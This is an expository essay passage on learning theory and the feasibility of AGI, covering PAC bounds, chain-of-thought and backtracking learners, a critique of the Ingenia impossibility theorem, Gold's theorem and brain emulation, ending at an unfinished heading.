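Prediction can accomplish most of what AIXI does. An agent that predicts its own future actions well, as some embedded versions of AIXI do, needs much less explicit planning.

Second, training can produce a good predictor. Companies train language models to minimise log-loss, the average number of bits needed to store the next piece of text using the model's probabilities. Suppose a network trains on sequences from many different programs, without being told which program produced each one. It gets the lowest average loss by weighing all the programs that fit the sequence so far, as Solomonoff's method does. With a large enough network and a varied enough set of programs, this could in principle approach Solomonoff's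 predictions. Training on a large part of the internet would then roughly approximate the same thing.

Third, developers can add planning and search to the predictor, which would make it an agent roughly like AIXI.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that the current approach might reach well beyond human level without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle. But they call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive", and list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as weaknesses of present systems. They also acknowledge that recent progress has not come mainly from the theory of AIXI.

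The second step has the largest gap. It describes the network with the lowest possible loss, but doesn't show that training finds that network or how much data and computation it would take to get close. Internet text is also a sample of human writing, not of all programs, so a network could predict it very well and still do badly on tasks that people seldom write about. To turn this argument into a sufficiency statement, someone would have to prove how quickly a network of realistic size learns from a realistic amount of data.

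## What learning theory guarantees with realistic resources

Learning theory studies how much data and computation a learner needs. Its central idea is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees m examples, each pairing a situation drawn at random from some distribution with the right response to it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must produce a rule that responds wrongly to at most a fraction ε of new situations from the same distribution. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ.

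### How many examples are enough

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class of rules, H, and one of them is always right. It can pick any rule that agrees with all the examples, as long as

m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)),

where |H| is the number of rules. The proof is short. A bad rule, one that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time, gets m random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them gets all the examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). The bound on m keeps this below δ.

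H could be the class of all programs of up to 10⁹ bits, Turing's guess at the storage a machine would need to play the imitation game well. Then ln|H| is about 6.9 × 10⁸. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 7 × 10¹⁰ examples. Program length accounts for nearly all of them, at about 69 examples per bit, and δ adds only 300. A person who saw one example a second for 16 hours a day would need about 40 lifetimes to see them all, but the amount is realistic for a machine because companies train language models on trillions of words.

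The bound is useful despite the no-free-lunch theorem because H leaves out almost every conceivable rule. If H contained every way of answering yes or no to 100-bit questions, the bound would require more examples than there are questions.

Even if no rule in H is perfect, a learner can come within one percentage point of the best one using at most (2/ε²) × (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) examples, or about 1.4 × 10¹³ for the same programs.

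This is nearly a sufficiency statement, but it gives no bound C on computation. The learner has to find a program that agrees with all the examples, and there are about 2 to the power of a billion programs to try. Universal search would be just as impractical, and for some classes of rule there is probably no fast way to find a matching program.

The guarantee also covers only new situations from the same distribution as the examples. A program that learned to drive on dry roads may fail every time it drives on ice. An agent's own mistakes can also lead it into situations that its teachers never faced. Even in familiar situations, ε limits only the average error rate. If one situation in a thousand is an emergency, a program can get every emergency wrong and still meet the 1 per cent target.

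### Representing, training and generalising

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which compute their outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A proof that such a network can learn a task has to show three separate things: that some setting of the weights gives the right rule, that training can find such a setting, and that the trained network will generalise, meaning that it does well on new situations.

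In 2019 Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave an encouraging answer to the question about settings. They proved that an idealised transformer can simulate any Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. Transformers are the networks behind most language models. They read a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to each possible next token, using a mechanism called attention to pick out the earlier tokens that matter most. Roughly, the transformer in the proof keeps a log of the machine's steps and uses attention to look up what the machine last wrote at its current position on the tape.

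The proof assumes that the transformer calculates with unlimited precision, that its attention can select exactly one earlier position, and that it can write as long a log as it needs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later proved that precision growing with the logarithm of the text's length is enough for computations that take polynomial time. Real transformers have fixed precision and a limited memory for text, but real computers are finite too. A larger weakness than these assumptions is that the mathematicians chose the weights by hand.

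Developers find weights by gradient descent. A computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the network's errors on some examples, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that helps, and repeats. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, proved that this can take exponentially many steps on a task that resembles school multiplication. Given two m-digit numbers, a and b, the network has to predict the last digit of

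a₀b₍ₘ₋₁₎ + a₁b₍ₘ₋₂₎ + … + a₍ₘ₋₁₎b₀.

This is one of the middle digits of a × b if the carries are ignored. The training is end to end, meaning the examples contain questions and answers but no working.

The proof considers m! versions of the task, each of which shuffles the digits of a in a different fixed order. To learn the right version, the network needs a gradient that depends on the order. But the gradients are almost the same for nearly all orders. Their average squared distance from a direction that doesn't depend on the order at all is at most

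(number of weights) × (1/m! + e²/2ᵐ),

provided that training caps the size of each entry in the gradient. For 100-digit numbers and a network with a trillion weights, this is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸, so each step tells the network almost nothing about which order is right.

Gradient descent fails on this task even though the task needs little data. There are 100! possible orders, so about 37,000 examples are enough under the PAC bound. If the examples give the exact digit, a laptop can find the order by solving linear equations with 10,000 unknowns.

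The theorem doesn't quite cover ordinary multiplication. In its examples, the right digit appears only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a transformer treats all orders alike, so the normal order must be as hard to learn as the others. That is plausible for an untrained network, but not for one already trained on a lot of arithmetic.

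The simple bound on generalisation is too loose to be useful for large networks. For a network with a trillion 16-bit weights, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 per cent would take about 10¹⁵ examples, which is more text than anyone has. Large networks generalise from much less, so the bound must be missing something about the tasks or the training.

### Learning from worked steps

Writing out the steps helps neural networks learn long multiplication, as it helps children. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn to multiply long numbers from examples that showed only the problem and the answer, but succeeded when the examples broke the multiplication into easier steps. AI researchers call a series of written steps a chain of thought.

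In 2023 Eran Malach gave a theoretical explanation of how a learner can master a calculation through very simple steps, even if the whole calculation is hard to learn in one go. If a single rule determines each token from the ones before it, and the learner can efficiently learn rules of that kind, it can treat each token in the worked examples as a separate exercise. It can then produce whole solutions by applying the rule repeatedly. Malach showed that this works for any task that an efficient deterministic algorithm can do, if the examples record the algorithm's steps.

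In 2025, Nirmit Joshi and colleagues bounded the number of examples needed to learn to write a solution of T tokens. According to *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), their bound grows as d × log T, where d measures how varied the rules are, so going from a thousand tokens to a million only doubles it. A later result by Li removes T from the bound, so learning to write a long solution takes no more examples than learning to write one token. However, the learner in that proof is "far from practical".

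Worked steps can also reduce the number of examples needed by making wrong rules easier to spot. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) replaces ε in the PAC bound with a measure of how often two rules differ in either their steps or their answers. Suppose every rule that gives wrong answers more than 1 per cent of the time also produces steps that differ from the correct ones on at least half of all questions. Each example then rules out a given bad rule with probability at least one half, whereas the answer alone might do so with probability of only about one in a hundred. For programs of up to 10⁹ bits, the number of examples needed falls from 7 × 10¹⁰ to about 10⁹.

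Splitting a problem into steps also helps with unfamiliar situations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, give the example of 7 × 26. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can still work it out as 7 × 2 = 14, 14 × 10 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182.

Mistakes can carry over into later steps. Zhang and colleagues proved that the resulting error can stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially. Suppose each of 100 steps adds an error of size 1. If each step also shrinks the existing error by 10 per cent, the total never exceeds 10. If the existing error stays the same size, the total reaches 100, and if it grows by 10 per cent at each step, the total reaches about 138,000. Zhang and colleagues also showed that without some stability of this kind there is no limit on the damage, even if the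 model is almost exactly right about every question.

### A learner that backtracks

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua think the theories of Malach and Joshi assume too much. People can express the same step in many ways, so no rule fixes the next word in ordinary writing. If someone already has an efficient algorithm that generates the worked steps, there is usually little reason to learn that algorithm. Textbooks also show finished solutions without the false starts that led to them.

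Their example is a proof that no whole numbers a, b and c without a common factor satisfy a² + b² = 6c². Someone might start by comparing the sizes of the numbers and get stuck, then look at remainders after division by 2 and find no contradiction, because both sides can be even. The attempt that works, and the only one a textbook would print, uses remainders after division by 3. The right side leaves no remainder, while the left side leaves 1 or 2, because squares leave 0 or 1 and a and b can't both be multiples of 3.

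Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore treat reasoning as a search through meaningful steps, each perhaps a sentence or a paragraph long. They make two assumptions about what a model can efficiently learn:

- **Proposing steps.** Whenever the steps so far can still lead to a solution, the model proposes a good next step with probability at least γ, which may be well below 1. A small fraction of cases may be exceptions.
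- **Backtracking.** Once a wrong line of reasoning has gone on for long enough, the model can nearly always identify the last step that was still on a path to a solution.

They also assume access to a validator, a program that reliably checks whether a complete chain of steps is sound and leads to a correct answer. The validator could itself be a trained model. Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with the problems in NP.

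Their algorithm, the Diligent Learner, learns from finished solutions by working backwards:

1. It removes the last step from each solution and trains the model to supply it.
2. The model makes several attempts at the missing step, and the validator checks them. Correct attempts become new examples of good steps, and failures become examples of when to backtrack.
3. The algorithm then removes the last two steps, then the last three, and so on. The model already knows how to finish from the later points, so the algorithm can give up on any new step that doesn't lead to a solution after a limited search.

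When the trained model is given a new problem, it writes one step after another until it either marks the problem as solved or backtracks to an earlier step and tries again. It must also backtrack if a chain reaches the maximum length, T. Its input leaves out the branches it has abandoned, which keeps that input similar to the ones in training.

The guarantee allows at most B attempts at each step, where

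B = ln(T/δ)/γ, rounded up.

If the model violates either assumption in at most a fraction γδ/(2T) of cases, it finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ and backtracks at most (B − 1)(T − 1) times.

For example, if γ = 0.2, T = 100 and δ = 0.01, then B is 47, and the model solves the problem at least 96 per cent of the time with at most 4,554 backtracks. Without backtracking, its chance of getting 50 steps right in a row could be as low as 1 in 10³⁵.

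The hard requirement to meet is the low fraction of exceptions, which is 1 in 100,000 in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that the model can still succeed if it often doesn't go back far enough, because it can backtrack again. Going back too far has to be rare, because it throws away good work.

They also describe problems on which the Diligent Learner succeeds and common training methods fail. In one, a traveller has to choose between two roads. The signs that show which to take are extremely hard to learn to read, but each road is easy to follow, and at its end the traveller can see whether it was the right one. A model that has only imitated perfect journeys picks the wrong road half the time and doesn't know to turn round. Over 20 such choices in a row, it gets all of them right about once in a million attempts. When the Diligent Learner picks the wrong road, it goes back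 to the last junction and takes the other one.

In this problem, reinforcement learning that rewards only complete successes does no better, because almost every attempt fails and gives it nothing to learn from. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua saw no good reason to expect backtracking to emerge by itself.

### When search and reinforcement learning help

In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) found a setting in which backtracking does emerge. A path splits into W corridors, each crossed by K streams, with L bridges over every stream. The model must reach the end of a particular corridor. If it goes down the wrong one, it has to cross all the streams again to get out. After each crossing on the way back, one path leads towards the exit and L bridges lead the wrong way. A model that has only imitated perfect routes never learned what to do here, so it chooses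 at random and repeatedly heads back into the corridor.

Wei and Kim proved that such a model needs time proportional to W × Lᴷ. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching the target and penalises long routes, reduces this to W × K. With 5 corridors (W), 10 streams (K) and 5 bridges over each stream (L), the time falls from about 49 million units to 50, ignoring constant factors. Training another model on the routes that reinforcement learning produces works equally well.

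This doesn't contradict Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua. Wei and Kim let each attempt run until it reaches the target, so even an untrained model backtracks by accident and eventually receives a reward. Their model is also just a table of probabilities for the next move, far simpler than a transformer, and it starts with a perfect map.

The Diligent Learner deletes its failed attempts, while most current reasoning models keep theirs in context and comment on them. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) studies how much this helps. If the model can usually identify the earliest mistake in a failed attempt, even if it must first repeat the mistake several times, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution. If it can identify mistakes only in the second half of the solution, its chance of choosing the right first step may not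 improve for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, where n is the number of steps, which is about a billion attempts for a 60-step solution.

The value of γ matters less in this theorem, because the number of attempts grows only with log(1/γ). But the theorem requires the model never to resume from a step it has already marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues also proved that encouraging a step that looks right but is wrong makes success less likely.

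Kim, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, modelled a different difficulty, in which most steps are routine and progress depends on rare steps that introduce new ideas. A model can spend a long time reworking the same ideas before it takes such a step. Search can identify these rare steps, and reinforcement learning can then make them more common. Within limits, making them ten times as likely reduces the expected time to a solution tenfold.

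### Do the assumptions hold outside puzzles?

Researchers have begun to test the assumptions on problems with exact rules. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) turned the Diligent Learner into a practical training method for small language models. Compared with training only on correct solutions, the method raised the success rate by about 73 percentage points on finding a path through a hidden network, 17 to 18 points on 4 × 4 Sudoku and 13 points on rearranging stacks of blocks. This is good evidence that models can learn to backtrack, but all of these tasks have a program that checks every move perfectly.

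Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured γ directly on an artificial task. A model has to reconstruct a long logical formula one term at a time, using the terms found so far and some new data. Finding a later term takes no more new data than finding an earlier one, and a fairly simple program can do it. But the models' chance of finding the next term collapsed as the formula got longer, and it collapsed sooner for smaller models than for the best ones. When the models could write and run code, the researchers saw no such collapse. A fixed γ may therefore be a reasonable assumption for a model with tools but a poor one without them.

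Nobody has a comparable measurement for ordinary tasks. Koplow and colleagues point out that people can divide the same task into steps in many ways, and γ depends on the division. Drafting a report's introduction, for example, could count as one step or fifty. Some of the steps may also have appeared in the training data, which would make the model look better at reasoning than it is. Koplow and colleagues also cite OpenAI's reported solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that models have some ability to reason beyond their training data. But we can't estimate γ from one success without knowing how many attempts failed.

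The assumption that a validator exists is the hardest to extend to open-ended work. Proof-checking software can validate a mathematical proof, and tests can catch many errors in a program. For advice to a friend or a plan for a company, the only check may be a human opinion or a result that arrives years later. If the validator is a trained model, its errors matter more as the search gets longer. If it wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 bad solutions, a search that submits 4,000 of them will almost certainly get one accepted, unless it finds a good solution first.

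Backtracking also assumes that the learner can return to where it was, but many actions in human life can't be undone. Irreversible actions also limit the theorems about AIXI. An agent could search through simulated actions before taking real ones, but it would need a model of the world accurate enough to show which plans fail. The theorems don't cover how it would learn such a model.

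## The proof that human-like AI cannot be learned, and its flaw

Most of the theorems so far give conditions under which a machine can learn. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that no machine can learn to behave like a person in a realistic amount of time, even with perfect data and any learning method, including those not yet invented. They call this result the Ingenia Theorem. The proof establishes a fact about learning in general, not about human behaviour.

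### An engineer with perfect data

The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can freely use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. They reason that if the task is intractable for Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who work with messy data from the internet.

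In the formal version, which they call AI-by-Learning, each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. People might respond to s with any of the behaviours in a smaller set, B_s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, that satisfies

Pr[ A(s) is in B_s ] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the score a machine would get by choosing behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. K is the memory available to Ingenia. The method needs only a reasonable chance of success. Both this chance and the margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than a fixed power of n, such as 1/n².

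This is a very low bar. Suppose situations are 1,000 bits long and there are two possible behaviours, one of them right. If the required chance of success and the required margin above guessing are both 1/n², Ingenia would succeed if one attempt in a million produced a program that was right 50.0001 per cent of the time. The theorem is therefore close to the reverse of a sufficiency statement, since it is meant to rule out every algorithm that uses polynomial amounts of data and computation, even when the required accuracy is barely above chance.

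### From learning to an NP-hard problem

The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone has a source of examples, each consisting of an n-bit string and a label that is either 0 or 1. They know that one of two things is true, and have to work out which:

- some fast program of at most k bits gets every label right
- no program of at most k bits, however slow, does noticeably better than a coin flip.

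"Noticeably" has an exact meaning here. In the second case, no program is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If n is 1,000 and c is 1/2, the limit is about 50.00000003 per cent.

The two cases are hard to tell apart, because someone who has searched for a perfect program without finding one can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it. The computer scientist Ker-I Ko raised a version of this question around 1990 and showed that the most common kinds of proof couldn't settle it. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that the problem is NP-hard, using a randomized translation from other NP problems.

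Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times on new examples, which produces many programs.
3. Test all the programs on further examples and pick the one with the best score.
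4. If that program does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists and each run has a one-in-a-million chance of success, five million runs have a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one success. If no perfect program exists, none of the five million programs can beat chance by more than a tiny amount, except by luck in the test. About 4 × 10¹³ test examples would make such luck very unlikely. These numbers are huge, but they grow only polynomially with n, so the procedure counts as fast. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

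That isn't yet a contradiction, because nobody has proved that such a method doesn't exist. The theorem assumes that no fast algorithm can solve every problem in NP, even one that uses randomness and is occasionally wrong. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly, so a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough to make the theorem unconditional. None of the complexity results of 2026 settles either question, although Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) discusses whether an AI-generated proof of P ≠ NP might be close. Most theorists believe both claims, so the argument's flaw lies elsewhere.

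Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades will be wrong in exponentially many situations and won't meet even Ingenia's low standard, so systems that seem human-like are only "decoys". They also argue that building language, reasoning and perception separately and then joining them wouldn't help, because a fast way of doing that would be a fast way of building the whole.

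### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples drawn from the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. The proof needs this because the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people. A method that learned human behaviour very well but nothing else would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not rule it out.

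The same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify photographs. Guerzhoy's example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Replacing "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" leaves the mathematics unchanged, but a neural network learned to classify those images well in 2012. The proof would also show that computers can't learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, a task that a beginner could program in a few minutes.

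The proof does show that, if the complexity assumption is true, no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can follow. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have accepted this general idea since Valiant's work in 1984. It is a worst-case result, meaning that every such method fails on some distribution. It doesn't follow that human behaviour is one of those distributions.

Guerzhoy compares this with satisfiability, or SAT, a standard NP-hard problem about whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Suppose a host is deciding whom to invite to dinner, and has these conditions:

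- Ann or Bob must come.
- Bob must stay away or Carl must come.

If the host leaves out Ann, Bob has to come, and then Carl does too. When every condition has only two options, as in the easy version called 2-SAT, a computer can follow each chain of forced choices quickly, and if a chain ends in a contradiction, the first choice must have been wrong. If the conditions have three options, ruling out one still leaves a choice between two others, and the possibilities can multiply. The host's list is a SAT problem, and SAT is NP-hard, but the host can solve this list in seconds.

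Van Rooij and colleagues say their idealised conditions give a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Those conditions make Ingenia's task easier than an engineer's by providing perfect data, but they also make it harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution, so the result is not a lower bound.

### A bar that is too low and a program that is too short

The low bar makes the theorem look stronger, but a program can clear it for real human behaviour without learning anything. Suppose the situations are typed questions, the behaviours are 12-character replies, and each question has a million acceptable replies. A random 96-bit string will be acceptable about once in 8 × 10²² tries. A program that always answers "I don't know" will do far better, even if that reply is acceptable for only one question in a thousand. It beats chance by about 0.1 percentage points,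 and there is no reason for that margin to shrink towards zero as the questions get longer. So existing AI systems can't all fail to meet Ingenia's standard. A higher bar would avoid this problem, but van Rooij and colleagues would then have to say what counts as human-like.

The size limit K also matters. In Hirahara's hard cases, a perfect program, if one exists, just adds up certain digits of the string and reports whether the total is odd or even. Hirahara notes that finding a rule that fits the examples is easy, because a computer can do it by solving linear equations. It is hard to decide whether any such rule fits into a small enough program. Listing which digits of a 1,000-bit string to add up takes 1,000 bits, so the limit in the hard cases has to be lower than about 1,000 bits, which makes the program shorter than the description of a single situation.

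Van Rooij and colleagues mention that Ingenia can buy more memory, and in these cases a little more would solve the problem. Real AI systems are far from this limit. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up about 300,000 times as many bits as a prompt of a million words.

There are probably other rules that no fast method can learn, even if it can write much longer programs. Secure encryption depends on functions that are easy to compute but impossible to predict from examples without the key. But assuming that such functions exist is a stronger assumption than the one behind the Ingenia Theorem. No one has ruled out that NP problems might be hard only in rare cases and easy on average. If they are, then according to a result that Hirahara cites, a fast method could learn any efficient rule on any efficiently sampled distribution, as long as it could write longer programs.

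Theorists are still working out how learning relates to average difficulty. In 2026, Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* proved that NP is hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to estimate, within a certain factor, the length of the shortest program that predicts imperfect data well. This result also concerns artificial problems, so it doesn't repair the Ingenia Theorem.

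### Could someone repair the proof?

To repair the proof, someone would have to show that learning human behaviour is as hard as some problem already known to be hard. This is difficult because human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players nearly always follow the rules, and photographs of the world look nothing like random dots. Guerzhoy thinks a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be very interesting, but nobody has one.

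One possible approach starts from people's ability to carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to predict. Someone could encrypt a message by hand, and a machine trained only on encrypted messages would never learn to produce the right one. Guerzhoy raises several problems with this approach. People have limited working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. If the training data include these written steps, the task may become much easier, as it does for long multiplication. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, the task may be impossible, but then another person couldn't do it either. Most of the complicated algorithms that people follow probably also exist as computer programs, which a machine could learn from directly.

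Even if some human behaviour is unlearnable, a machine may not need to learn it. Very few people ever encrypt anything by hand, and the rest are still generally intelligent. A repaired proof would have to show that something general intelligence requires is unlearnable.

It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the built-in preferences that make a learner choose one generalisation over others that fit the same data. The networks that did well on ImageNet detect the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. Some other bias might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a bias, but nobody has proved that they can't find one.

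### The 2026 restatement and the problem of evolution

In their June 2026 preprint *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest, two of the original authors, repeat the claim that the 2024 proof shows machine learning needs astronomical resources to produce AGI, and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI". They don't mention Guerzhoy's objection, although *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the original proof, has also published his reply.

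Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it wouldn't support a comparison with the life of the sun. An exponential method can still be practical, as Bellman's is for thirty parcels. Van Rooij and Guest can't estimate how long engineers would need without knowing the constants, which the proof doesn't include.

The existence of humans also poses a difficulty for the proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, considers someone who believes that people are physical systems and that no physical process can tractably produce human-level language. Since a physical process on Earth did produce it, this person must believe either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP, as a few people do, than believe in such an unlikely event.

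Van Rooij and colleagues don't discuss this in their main argument, but they could reply that evolution never faced Ingenia's problem. Ingenia has to match a distribution of behaviour that already exists, whereas evolution had no human behaviour to copy, and a different intelligent species would have been just as much of a success. This reply removes the contradiction, but if evolution could produce general intelligence without solving AI-by-Learning, engineers might be able to as well.

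Children are a closer comparison, because they do learn from examples of human behaviour. They are born with some preferences, but a machine's designers can build in preferences too. Linguists have argued about a similar case for decades.

### Gold's theorem and how children learn to talk

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that learning a language from examples can be impossible, even with unlimited time and computation. In his model, a language is a set of allowed sentences, and the learner knows which languages are candidates. A teacher picks one and presents only its sentences, in any order, eventually including every one. After each sentence, the learner guesses the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always guesses correctly.

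Using numbers instead of sentences makes it easier to see how this can fail. Language 1 contains all the even numbers and the number 1. Language 2 also contains 3, language 3 also contains 5, and so on. One more language, "everything", contains all the positive whole numbers.

The teacher presents 1 and a series of even numbers until the learner guesses language 1. Then the teacher adds 3 and continues with even numbers until the learner guesses language 2, then adds 5, and so on. If at some stage the learner never guesses the language that fits, the teacher keeps to that language and the learner fails. Otherwise, the teacher eventually presents every number, so the correct language contains every number. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times, so it also fails.

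Gold showed that the same thing happens whenever the candidates include every finite language and at least one infinite language. Most of the standard mathematical models of grammar meet this condition. Yet children learn to talk mainly by listening, and adults don't often correct their grammar.

Children do learn to talk, and Gold himself suggested several ways to reconcile this with his result. Human languages might be a much narrower set than the models of grammar allow, children might receive corrections in a form that nobody had noticed, or there might be limits on the order in which they hear sentences. In 1969 James Horning showed that the teacher's freedom to choose the sentences matters a great deal. If the sentences instead come at random from a probabilistic grammar, a learner can identify a wide range of grammars that it couldn't identify in Gold's model, because never hearing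 a particular kind of sentence is then evidence that it isn't allowed.

Gold's theorem is correct, and it was useful because it made people ask which of its assumptions fail for children. The Ingenia Theorem could be useful in the same way if researchers asked what makes human behaviour easier to learn than an arbitrary rule.

### Speaking a language without identifying it

In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's teacher but required the learner only to produce new sentences that belong to the language, without having to identify it. They proved that a learner can always do this if the candidate languages are all infinite and can be arranged in a numbered list. After some finite number of examples, every sentence it produces is new and belongs to the language.

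In the example with numbers, the learner can produce even numbers that the teacher hasn't used yet. These belong to every candidate language, so it doesn't matter which one is right.

The learner is also cautious in the general method. At each stage, it considers more of the list and discards the languages that don't fit the examples. It then looks for languages that are contained in every remaining language earlier in the list, and produces a new sentence from the last one it finds. Eventually the true language always passes this test, because the examples will have ruled out every earlier language that doesn't contain it. Any later language that passes must then be contained in the true one, so the learner's sentences are all correct from then on.

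This is encouraging for AI, because a machine can behave acceptably without working out exactly what process produces human behaviour. But it is far from a sufficiency statement. There is no general limit on how many examples the learner needs, and it may have to do a lot of computation. The learner can also be very narrow. The one in the example never has to say an odd number. Similarly, a machine could speak perfect English but only ever talk about the weather, which wouldn't be enough for a real conversation, where the other person can change the subject.

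### What a proof in either direction would need

A proof that AGI is impossible, like a proof that it is possible, still needs a mathematical property that human tasks have. To prove impossibility, that property would have to make every method fail, rather than allow one to succeed.

Another difficulty for the proof of impossibility is that, for any one distribution of behaviour that some program can match, a trivial method always succeeds. The method ignores the data and outputs that program. Nobody knows how to write such a method for human behaviour, but it exists mathematically. A proof of impossibility therefore has to limit what the method can have built in, for much the same reason that a sufficiency statement can't allow the data to include a finished AGI.

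Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger case against the claim that AGI is inevitable. If engineers are bound to find a program for AGI, they must have a search method that will succeed in a realistic amount of time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who makes the claim has to prove both that such a method can exist and that they have it. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Requiring proof is reasonable when the claim is that AGI is inevitable, but too strict when the claim is only that it is likely. The Wright brothers couldn't have proved in 1902 that they would fly, but their measurements gave them good reason to expect it.

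## Upper bounds from biology: copying a brain or rerunning evolution

Engineers who don't know an algorithm for general intelligence could use one from nature. They could copy a human brain into software in enough detail for the copy to think, or simulate evolution until it produced something as intelligent as a person. If someone filled in the details, either plan would be a sufficiency statement and would set an upper bound on the computation AGI requires. If copying a brain works with a certain amount of computation, AGI needs no more than that, though a more efficient method might need far less.

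### The emulation argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes the case for copying in three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that human-level AI will exist within centuries unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. A machine here means any system of parts that follow laws, including a heart. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its general pattern of behaviour.

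Critics such as Penrose deny that a computer can do what the brain does. Chalmers replies that AI doesn't have to run on an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on some exotic quantum process, engineers could build a machine that uses it too. He defends the third premise by judging intelligence only by behaviour.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that computers can simulate physics to any desired accuracy, but this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. An atom-by-atom simulation would be far too slow, so a practical emulation has to leave out nearly all the physical detail, and its builders have to know which details they can safely omit.

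### What a copy has to include

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which works like the original on the inside, from a simulation, which only produces the same outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. AGI doesn't need any particular person's memories, but it does have to cope with unfamiliar situations, where a model that has learned only the outputs is more likely to fail.

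An emulation needs at least four kinds of information:

- The wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which. Some of the connections are gap junctions, which pass electrical signals directly between cells and which existing maps often miss.
- The behaviour of the cells and synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). This includes how strong each synapse is, how quickly it acts and how it changes with experience. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells in a dead brain but very little of their chemistry, and none of their activity.
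- The level of detail that is enough. Besides neurons, the list of things that might matter includes hormones, the supporting cells called glia, and neuropeptides, which are small proteins that neurons use as slower chemical signals.
- The body and its surroundings, or a substitute for them. A brain with no senses and no way to speak or type couldn't take any test of intelligence.

The third item is the hardest to settle in advance. Zanichelli and colleagues found that experts disagree about whether an emulation must simulate individual molecules, and they think only experiments can answer the question.

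### How much computation a brain does

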